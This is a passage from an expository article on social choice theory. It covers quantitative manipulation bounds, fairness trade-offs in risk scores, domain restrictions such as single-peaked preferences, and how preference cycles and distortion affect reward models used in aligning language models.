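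*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved the first general bound. The proof follows the derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. If voters can rarely gain by lying, then whether A or B wins depends very little on where voters place C. We can then build a collective ranking that satisfies independence and rarely cycles. By the results above, this ranking must be close to trivial. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covered four or more options for *neutral* rules, which treat all options alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction.

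In the table, $n$ is the number of voters and $k$ the number of options. The distance ε is the share of results we would have to change to get a dictatorship, a rule with only two possible winners or, in the last row, any other rule that nobody can manipulate.

| Result | Rules covered | A random misreport pays with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three options, neutral | $C\varepsilon^2/n$ |
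| Friedgut and colleagues | Three options | $C\varepsilon^6/n$ |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more options, neutral | $\varepsilon^2/(10^9 n^4 k^{34})$ |
| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more options | $\varepsilon^{15}/(10^{41} n^{68} k^{167})$ |

The misreports in the last two rows only shuffle four neighbouring options on the ballot.

These papers call such probabilities "non-negligible", meaning that they fall no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. They can still be tiny. With 100 voters and three options, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is below 10⁻²⁵⁰. This is weaker than the original theorem, which guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 6¹⁰⁰, a share of about 10⁻⁷⁸. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them.

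These results weaken some researchers' hope that computational difficulty would protect elections from manipulation. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that, under some voting rules, finding a false ballot that helps the voter is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most others may still be easy. With 20 options there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots, yet a voter who only reorders four neighbouring options has fewer than 400 changes to try. The theorems show that such changes work often enough that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", as Isaksson and colleagues put it.

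The difficulty of finding a profitable lie therefore does not guarantee honest voting, though it may still help in some elections. Friedgut and colleagues point out that real votes are not uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie efficiently. In large plurality elections, the main obstacle for a lone voter is that her vote rarely affects the result. With $n$ voters, the share of profiles in which any single voter can gain by lying shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many voters make such profiles at least roughly ten times rarer. Organised groups can still change results that no single voter could.

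### The accounting identity for fairness

Better predictions reduce the conflict between fairness criteria, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation that shows by how much. The conflict in Arrow's theorem, by contrast, does not go away with more voters.

Let $Y$ be 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else, let $G$ be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let $Z$ be the score. The score must be calibrated for the population as a whole but need not be calibrated within each group. The derivation uses the law of total covariance, under which the covariance of two quantities, when people are sorted into categories, is their average covariance within the categories plus the covariance of their category averages.

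First sort people by score. Let $M$, for miscalibration, be the average covariance of $Y$ and $G$ among people with the same score. At each score, the average of $Y$ is the score itself, so

$$\text{Cov}(Y,G) = M + \text{Cov}(Z,G).$$

Next sort them by outcome. Let $I$, for imbalance, be the average covariance of $Z$ and $G$ among people with the same outcome. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of people with and without the outcome, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ the shares of those people who belong to group A. Then

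$$\text{Cov}(Z,G) = I + \text{Var}(Y)(m_1-m_0)(g_1-g_0).$$

Since $\text{Cov}(Y,G)$ equals $\text{Var}(Y)(g_1-g_0)$, combining the equations gives

$$M + I = \text{Var}(Y)\,(1-m_1+m_0)\,(g_1-g_0).$$

For a calibrated score, $\text{Var}(Y)(m_1-m_0)$ is the variance of $Z$, and $\text{Var}(Y)-\text{Var}(Z)$ is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $(Y-Z)^2$. Therefore

$$M + I = \text{MSE} \times (g_1-g_0).$$

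Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the *total unfairness budget*. If $M$ and $I$ are both zero, then prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

In the earlier example with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.165. Group A contains 5/7 of the people with the outcome and 5/13 of those without it, a gap of 0.330. The budget is the error multiplied by this gap, or 0.054. The scores are calibrated within each group, so imbalance must account for the whole budget. On average, people with the outcome score 0.18 higher in group A than in group B, and people without it score 0.27 higher. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population with that outcome multiplied by the two groups' shares of those people. The weights are 1/14 and 2/13, so the weighted sum is 0.18/14 + 0.27 × 2/13 = 0.054, which equals the budget.

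We can compare this with the more accurate tool from the previous section and with a tool that gives everyone the overall base rate of 0.35.

| Tool | Squared error | Score gap, people with the outcome | Score gap, people without it | Difference in risk at the same score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.054 |
| More accurate | 0.109 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.036 |
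| Same score for everyone | 0.228 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

The more accurate tool cuts the weighted total of the gaps and miscalibration by a third, but the gap among people with the outcome grows slightly. Greater accuracy lowers the total without necessarily lowering each part. Giving everyone the same score removes both gaps but raises the total, which then consists entirely of miscalibration.

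The budget is a minimum for the violations rather than a maximum, because the two terms have signs and can offset each other. A large imbalance in one direction can coexist with large miscalibration in the other. Moving the budget from one term to the other also changes which group is harmed. If a high score leads to detention, positive imbalance harms members of group A, who get higher scores than people in group B with the same outcome. Positive miscalibration favours members of group A, because their risk is higher than that of people in group B with the same score.

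Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data and on three datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. As they gave four types of model more information, accuracy improved and the total fell, closely following the equation. Because the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the quantities can be estimated well. Their tests of standard methods for making models fairer are more informative. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and often increased the total by making predictions worse. In the COMPAS data, penalising the gap among people with the outcome reversed the sign of the gap among everyone else.

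The conflict can disappear when the outcome is not a simple yes or no. Suppose the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a tool that detects only whether it is above one half predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group A makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, and Group B makes up the rest. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are then 0.70 and 0.30, and the tool makes errors. But people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score.

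This works because group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the tool already has. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if group A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions never change by more than the outcomes do. The example violates the second condition because the prediction jumps by 0.5 as the outcome passes one half.

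### Several criteria within a tolerance

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners don't need exact equality and often have more room than the theorem suggests. They rounded precision and both error rates to whole percentage points and counted the mathematically possible combinations for different pairs of base rates. They call these combinations "feasible models", although none was trained. When the three measures had to be equal across groups, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points raised the number to 199,314.

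They found more combinations for base rates of 40 and 50 percent than for 10 and 20 percent, although both pairs differ by 10 percentage points. Chouldechova's identity explains this, because it contains the odds $p/(1-p)$. The odds differ by a factor of 1.5 between 40 and 50 percent, and by a factor of 2.25 between 10 and 20 percent.

Suppose the base rates are 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and each measure may differ by at most 5 points. An accurate tool can manage this. For example, it could have these rates:

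| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 85% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 3.5% |

If precision is only 65 percent in A and 60 percent in B, the tool must miss about 84 percent of the people with the outcome in A and 79 percent in B to stay within the tolerance. When a tool flags hardly anyone, both groups have low false positive rates and high false negative rates, so the gaps between them are small whether or not the tool is useful.

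A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. In the table, people without the outcome are still 2.4 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A, a larger ratio than the one ProPublica objected to in COMPAS.

Bell and colleagues also used five real datasets to test whether any selection of people could approximately meet all three criteria, with precision of up to 70 percent. For employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42 to 50 percent across racial groups, they found such a selection whatever share of people they had to select. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27 percent among rural students and 9 percent among urban ones, they found none. For diabetes risk, with 90 percent of women and 45 percent of men affected, they found one only when selecting 5 to 10 percent of patients. Because they searched using the true outcomes,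 their results show only whether a suitable selection exists. A model that doesn't know the outcomes in advance might not find it.

Tolerances also add up over many criteria. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups meet $m$ separate criteria to within a tolerance $t$, but their data differ by more than $\sqrt{m}\,t$ on an overall measure, the groups violate some other criterion. With nine criteria and a tolerance of 0.01, any overall difference above 0.03 guarantees such a violation.

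## Restricting the cases a rule must handle

The previous section's figures for majority cycles apply when voters rank the options at random. Real preferences usually have more structure. If we know enough about that structure in advance, a rule only has to handle the profiles that fit it, and majority voting may never produce a cycle on those profiles.

### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge and must decide whether to serve it cold, warm or hot.

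| Bear | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

Preferences are *single-peaked* if we can place the options along a single shared line so that each person likes options less and less as we move away from their favourite in either direction. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Here the line runs from cold to hot. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so the majority ranks them warm, hot, cold.

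The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always produces an ordering when preferences are single-peaked, the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally. If the voters line up by their favourites, from coldest to hottest, the median voter and everyone before her prefer her favourite to anything hotter, and together they are a majority. The same argument covers anything colder, so her favourite beats every other option. We can then remove it and repeat the argument, because preferences among the remaining options are still single-peaked. Each winner beats everything that comes after it, so the result is an ordering.

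On this domain, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The group's ranking matches Baby's, but he is not a dictator, because Papa and Mama could outvote him if they agreed. The restriction also avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result. If each bear names a temperature and the median is chosen, Papa can't make the porridge hotter by exaggerating, and naming something colder can only move the result away from what he wants.

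The restriction excludes most rankings, since with ten options on a fixed line, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked. Even when every ranking is single-peaked, majority voting can produce intransitive ties if the number of voters is even. If one bear ranks the temperatures hot, warm, cold and another ranks them warm, cold, hot, then hot ties with both warm and cold, although both bears prefer warm to cold.

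Restricting the preferences that people can have, even severely, doesn't always prevent majority cycles. In Arrow's example, selfish people divide a pie, and the cycles remain even though each person is assumed to want only a larger share. The same happens if the bears divide twelve bowls and each simply wants more. Suppose Papa, Mama and Baby get 6, 4 and 2. Mama and Baby would vote to change this to 2, 6 and 4. Papa and Baby would then vote for 4, 2 and 6, and Papa and Mama would vote to return to 6, 4 and 2.

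### Value restriction and deliberation

In 1966 Sen proposed a more general condition, *value restriction*. For any three options, there must be one that everyone agrees is not the best, or one that everyone agrees is not the worst, or one that everyone agrees is not in the middle. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the option lying between the other two as the worst. So do preferences in which everyone ranks the same divisive proposal either first or last.

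To see why this prevents cycles, take an odd number of voters without ties. If a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, the two majorities share at least one voter, whose ranking must be ABC. If a majority also prefers C to A, the same reasoning shows that somebody has the ranking BCA and somebody has CAB. A cycle therefore requires all three of Condorcet's rankings. Between them they put every option in every place, which value restriction rules out. (Without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so this covers longer lists too.)

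One unusual voter can be enough to bring back a majority cycle. Suppose 50 people rank three options ABC and 50 rank them BCA. These preferences are single-peaked. If one more voter ranks the options CAB, then A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

Groups can still become less likely to cycle by moving closer to single-peakedness. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion has this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens rank policy options before and after discussing them. After discussion, participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants seem to have agreed more about what the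 choice was about, which is enough for Black's result, though they didn't generally agree more about what to do. But the organisers choose the options and briefing materials, so some of the shared structure may come from those choices.

### Restrictions for the other theorems

Sen's paradox depends on meddlesome preferences, but people can avoid it without being indifferent to each other. Suppose everyone has a favourite colour for their own house, whatever the neighbours do, and considers other people's houses only to break ties. If they all get their favourites, any other arrangement changes somebody's house, and that person objects, so no unanimous preference can conflict with anyone's rights. This restriction excludes the neighbours who cared more about each other's houses than their own. It also excludes Ana, who wanted to take the diet place herself partly to protect Ben, so it rules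 out some kind preferences as well as prudish ones.

In population ethics, the corresponding restriction is on population size. If a ranking only has to compare populations of the same size, the total view meets all four conditions of Arrhenius's simpler theorem, even if the populations contain different people. A looser limit on differences in size is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in the earlier example. On the total view, 1,000 people at welfare level 100 are better than any population of up to 33,333 people at level 3, and most policies change the size of a population by far less than a factor of 33. But restricting size excludes the choices that made the theorem interesting, such as whether the long-run population should be small and flourishing or enormous.

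The fairness theorem already includes restrictions, since its conditions can all hold at once if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it, as Hedden's coins showed. A court also can't make base rates equal, at least if people's behaviour is fixed.

### When base rates respond to the rule

The two-step method of Penn and Patty, which equalises error rates first and base rates second, relies on behaviour that responds to the rule. Each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying a tax, at a personal cost $c$. A favourable decision from the institution is worth $r$. Someone who complies receives it with probability $T$, and someone who doesn't receives it with probability $F$, so a person complies if

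$$c \le r(T-F).$$

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are this low, so it depends on $r$, which Penn and Patty call the *stakes*. They give three examples with normally distributed costs. The table shows stakes that equalise the base rates if complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 25 percentage points in both groups.

| Costs in groups X and Y | Comply without incentives | Stakes | Comply with these stakes |
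|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spread out, higher on average in Y | X 50%, Y 16% | X 0, Y 4 | Both 50% |
| More spread out in X, higher on average in Y | X 50%, Y 16% | Both 8 | Both 84% |
| More spread out in X, lower on average in Y | X 50%, Y 84% | Both −8 | Both 16% |

In the first example, fewer people in Y than in X would comply whenever both groups face the same stakes, so only unequal stakes can equalise the base rates. The solution in the table gives members of X nothing for a favourable decision. In the second example, a large enough reward equalises the base rates with the same stakes for both groups. Equal stakes also work in the third, but only if the institution penalises the people it classifies favourably until hardly anyone complies. That would be a terrible policy, even though it meets both statistical criteria.

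Equal, non-negative stakes work only if there is some cost of zero or more at which the same share of each group would comply. The institution must also know how costs are distributed in each group. Penn and Patty restrict their model to behaviour that people can still change, which excludes past criminal history and medical diagnoses. New arrests fit only partly, because they depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

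### Cycles among answers from AI systems

A reward model gives each answer a number, so its ranking of answers can't contain a cycle. If a majority of raters prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards must contradict the majority preference on at least one pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, such cycles are the only obstacle to matching the majority on every pair. Without a cycle, the majority's preferences form a ranking, and we can assign rewards to match it.

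They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, even if the number of annotators stays fixed. They assume that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking of all the answers. Either all rankings are equally likely, or annotators build their rankings from the top down, choosing each answer from those left with a probability proportional to its weight.

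When all rankings are equally likely, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. If the answers are split into separate groups of three and there are three annotators, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With $n$ answers, the chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore $(17/18)^{n/3}$. This gives at least a 43 percent chance of a cycle with 30 answers, and more than 99 percent with 300. The weighted version of the theorem requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, because if each answer had a thousand times the weight of the next, nearly everyone would give the same ranking.

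Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully. This is correct under their assumptions, but a single cycle among three answers is enough to rule out capturing preferences fully. Three hundred answers contain about 4.5 million groups of three, and on average 17 out of 18 of those groups don't cycle. The assumptions also give every ranking some chance of occurring, which excludes the kind of structure that Black and Sen described. If annotators had single-peaked preferences, there would be no cycles, however many answers they compared.

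How often cycles occur is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that real preferences can be cyclic. Cycles are harder to check for in the data used to train reward models, which usually consist of separate comparisons and not complete rankings. To find a majority cycle, we need several people's opinions on all three pairs among the same three answers.

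*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers the features that a reward model uses to tell answers apart. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, forming a cycle. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the two answers must have the same reward. This removes the cycle from the model's data, but it also removes the raters' preference between A and C. More detailed features restore both. Coarse features therefore restrict the cases a rule must handle, but they also ignore differences that people care about.

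They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As they increased the number of features, the loss from merging different answers fell, while the loss from preferences that no rewards could fit rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The second loss can occur even without cycles. If 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer A to C, there is no cycle, but a Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two figures must predict 69 percent for the third, so it can't fit all three. The experiments show that raters' preferences are hard to express as rewards, which is weaker evidence than majority cycles would be.

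### Limiting what the rule can output

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) restricts the rule's possible results rather than people's preferences. The rule uses a sample of people's opinions to rank the outcomes of many issues at once, and must choose from a permitted set of combinations. The permitted combinations might be construction plans that are compatible with each other, or the sets of preferences that a language model can be trained to express.

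Qiu proves that probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence conflict with a convergence condition whenever at least one issue is *cyclically privileged*, a property that depends on which combinations the rule may choose. Qiu also shows, in a precise sense, that the conflict occurs only if such an issue exists. Arrow's theorem is a special case in which every combination is permitted, which makes every issue cyclically privileged. A developer could in principle use the result to check whether a particular model escapes the impossibility, but would first have to know which combinations of preferences the model can express.

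Limiting the outputs can also create new conflicts. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that calculate rewards as a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum, with the rater's own weights, and calls the resulting problem *linear social choice*.

If raters rank answers by a linear function of a single feature, and three answers score 0, 1 and 2 on it, raters can only rank them in that order or the reverse, so majority voting can't cycle. With two features, any three answers that don't lie on a straight line can be ranked in all six ways, which makes Condorcet's cycle possible again. The restriction therefore doesn't prevent cycles in general, even though the reward model still can't express every ranking of a longer list.

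Bradley–Terry training in this setting can violate both unanimity and *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to agree with the majority on every pair if some set of weights would make it do so. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures also occur under a broad class of similar training objectives. This example is based on their proof, with the features named for illustration. Suppose 60 percent of raters like detail and warmth equally, while 40 percent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

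| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first group ranks the answers A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A, so the answer the first group prefers wins each comparison by 60 to 40. The best-fitting rewards put B exactly halfway between A and C. Detail falls in equal steps from A to C and warmth doesn't, so training gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero.

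Adding near-copies of all three answers leaves the weights almost unchanged. Suppose the copy of C has 0.001 less detail and 0.002 more warmth than C. The first group prefers the copy because it gains more warmth than it loses detail, and the second prefers it because it has less detail. Every rater therefore prefers the copy, but the reward model ranks it below C.

The difference between C and its copy is tiny, so this violation would do little harm by itself. But it shows that the reward model can get a unanimous preference wrong even with unlimited data and perfect training.

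### Restoring the conditions

Ge and colleagues offer a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top in the order given by Copeland's rule but skips an answer if no weights could put it there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It relies on the assumption that weighted sums describe every rater's preferences, which guarantees that a suitable ranking exists.

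Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, remove that assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's reward. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards follow every unanimous preference and, if there are no cycles, every majority preference. If there are cycles, they drop enough majority preferences to break them. But corrections for known answers cannot be applied to new ones, and the method could set all the weights to zero and rank the answers by the corrections alone. Their second version therefore also penalises mistakes the weighted sum makes without the corrections. On a dataset called Machine Deliberation, this weighted sum had 16 percent fewer violations than one from Bradley–Terry training.

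Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its size. They consider this especially important when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer can easily be better than another by every principle on a short list, whereas a large group of people will rarely be unanimous.

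Hollender and Kraiczy had more success restricting the training data. Any comparison between two answers has a direction, given by the difference between their features. In the example, no comparison among A, B and C points in nearly the same direction as the one between C and its copy, so the training data contain little information about that choice. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences all have the same length. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary.

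For Bradley–Terry training, we can see why by splitting the loss on a comparison that the reward model gets right by a margin of $z$ (negative if it gets the comparison wrong):

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) = \log\!\left(2\cosh\tfrac{z}{2}\right) - \tfrac{z}{2}.$$

The first term is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so with even coverage its average doesn't depend on which answers a rater prefers. For weights of a given overall size, the second term is smallest when they point in the same direction as the average of the raters' weights, with each rater's weights first scaled to the same length. If every rater prefers one answer to another, this average also gives that answer a higher reward. In the example, the average is about 0.02 for detail and 0.42 for warmth, so the copy of C now gets a higher reward than C.

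A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering all directions may require adding comparisons or reweighting the existing ones. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51 percent of raters share one set of weights and 49 percent share another, the condition requires the reward model to use only the first set. If two percent of the raters then move from the first group to the second, the model must switch entirely to the second set, whereas the average weights would barely change.

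## Using more information

We can allow all preferences, rather than ruling some out in advance, and use more information about them. In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number for how well off that person would be. Independence now requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on everyone's utilities for those two options.

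How much these numbers mean depends on what we assume we can measure. Sen expressed each assumption as a list of changes to the numbers that must not change the collective ranking, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change which city is warmer.

| What the numbers tell us | Changes that must make no difference |
|---|---|
| Each person's ranking (Arrow's assumption) | Replacing one person's numbers with any others in the same order |
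| Each person's own gains and losses | Changing one person's zero point or unit |
| Whether one person is better off than another | Applying the same order-preserving formula to everyone's numbers |
| Whether one person gains more than another | Changing one person's zero point, or everyone's unit together |

### Strength of preference is not enough

Sen proved that the information in the second row is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even though it includes how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

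Suppose Ruth's utilities for x and y are 10 and 5 in one profile and 3 and 2 in another. Dividing by five and adding one turns the first pair into the second, so the two pairs differ only in her unit and zero point. We can always find such a change if she prefers x to y in both profiles. So if each person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, we can convert everyone's utilities for x and y in the first profile into those in the second. This conversion must not affect the collective ranking of x and y, and by independence, utilities for other options can't affect it either. The ranking therefore depends only on who prefers x and who prefers y, so Arrow's theorem applies.

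A third option, z, would make the strengths meaningful, because we could say that Ruth's gain from y to x is twice her gain from z to y. We could then give each person's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0, and add up the scores. But a person's scores for the other options would depend on their favourite and least favourite, which violates independence, as Borda's rule does.

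### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Comparing utilities between people makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. One rule ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person. Economists adapted it from a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to goods such as income rather than to utility. Utilitarianism ranks options by total utility. Both rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, but they require different kinds of comparison between people.

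Suppose Ruth and Sam must choose between A and B. Each row below changes the original numbers in one way.

| Utilities | A (Ruth, Sam) | B (Ruth, Sam) | Higher total | Better for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 2 | 5, 4 | A, by 12 to 9 | B, by 4 to 2 |
| Sam's numbers tripled | 10, 6 | 5, 12 | B, by 17 to 16 | A, by 6 to 5 |
| 20 added to Sam's numbers | 10, 22 | 5, 24 | A, by 32 to 29 | A, by 10 to 5 |
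| Everyone's 10 replaced by 6 | 6, 2 | 5, 4 | B, by 9 to 8 | B, by 4 to 2 |

Tripling Sam's numbers reverses the choice under both rules, so neither rule works without some comparison between him and Ruth. Adding 20 to his numbers leaves the totals in the same order, because utilitarianism uses only gains and losses, and in moving from A to B Ruth still loses 5 and Sam still gains 2. The last change preserves every comparison of who is better off than whom, so Rawls's rule still chooses B. But it shrinks Ruth's loss to 1 and reverses the order of the totals.

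The drawback is that somebody has to supply the comparisons, though some conclusions don't require exact figures. In his Nobel lecture, Sen gave the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined losses. Similarly, A has the higher total as long as one of Sam's points is worth less than two and a half of Ruth's.

We also have reason to question the demand that rescaling make no difference. Sam's numbers might triple because we adopted a different unit, or because he became three times as sensitive to the choice. Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of scale. Requiring that rescaling not matter therefore means requiring that the real change not matter either, which is a much stronger claim. Morreau and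 Weymark propose a framework that records the scales separately.

### Grades

We can get more information than a ranking provides, without measuring utility, by asking people to grade the options. Grades such as "good" and "poor" are ordered, but they don't imply that one gap is twice as large as another. They distinguish "A is good and B is acceptable" from "A is good and B is terrible", while a ranking records only that A is above B in both cases.

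*Median grading* ranks options by their middle grade. With an odd number of people, it meets all of Arrow's conditions restated for grades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so independence holds, and medians can't form a cycle. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that grading was a possibility "not included in my theorem".

The next table applies the method to Condorcet's three rankings. It includes two sets of grades for voter 3, who ranks the options C, A, B in both.

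| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3, if strict | Voter 3, if lenient | Median, if strict | Median, if lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| B | Acceptable | Good | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| C | Terrible | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Poor |

If voter 3 is strict, B wins, although voters 1 and 3 both prefer A. Defenders of grading can accept this, since they think voter 2's strong objection to A should count. A more serious problem is that A wins if voter 3 is lenient, so the result can depend on how she uses the grading words even if her opinion of the options doesn't change.

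Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading, therefore insist that people must use a common language of grades. Morreau showed in *Grading in Groups* that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding each grade, a list of grades contains no more information than the rankings behind it, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Median grading thus also needs a form of interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's "good" means roughly what another's does.

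Research on human ratings suggests that this assumption is often false. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examined expert judgments of aesthetic quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of scores of 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

We can correct for such habits statistically. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated a separate baseline and stretch for each of 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and pulled the estimates for people with few ratings towards the average. This method predicted their other scores with 8.6 percent less error than a single correction for everyone. But it doesn't make scores comparable between people, because a person whose scores are 20 points above average may be a lenient grader or may really be more satisfied,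 and her scores are equally predictable either way.

### What comparisons leave out of training

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), common practice is to train on rankings rather than ratings, which are often kept only as metadata. The data are therefore ordinal, but training turns them into a single numerical reward. When people have similar preferences, we can infer how strong those preferences are from how often people choose each answer, but when preferences differ, the same frequencies can result from very different strengths.

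Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this can cost. They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If it is high, even a slight preference produces nearly consistent choices.

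Suppose $\beta$ is 5. A fifth of users give answer A a utility of 1 and answer B a utility of 0, while the rest give A 0 and B 0.1. The first group chooses A 99 percent of the time and the second chooses B 62 percent of the time, so each answer wins about half the comparisons. Yet the average utility of A is 0.20, and that of B is 0.08. If there are many answers like B, they all win about half the time too, and we can't tell from the comparisons which answer is A.

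*Distortion* is the highest average utility that the assistant could have achieved, divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case. With one comparison per person and enough possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. *Nash learning* achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, without fitting a reward. The table gives approximate values for large $\beta$ and unlimited data.

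| Method | Assistant may give any answer | Assistant must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward training | Between $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

The second column matters because developers usually penalise an assistant for moving too far from the model they started with. Gölz and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an example with three answers. In a version of their example with $\beta$ at 10, two people in 10,000 give B a utility of 1 and the other answers 0. Everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because two people prefer it. If almost all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher reward than A. The original model hardly ever gives C, so the assistant can only shift between A and B, and training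 pushes it towards B even though A's average utility is 500 times higher.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28 percent more utility. Their method, which lets the mix depend on which groups a user belongs to, reduced the figure to 1.08. It has the same worst-case bound as Nash learning, but the bound holds for every group at once, even if the groups overlap.

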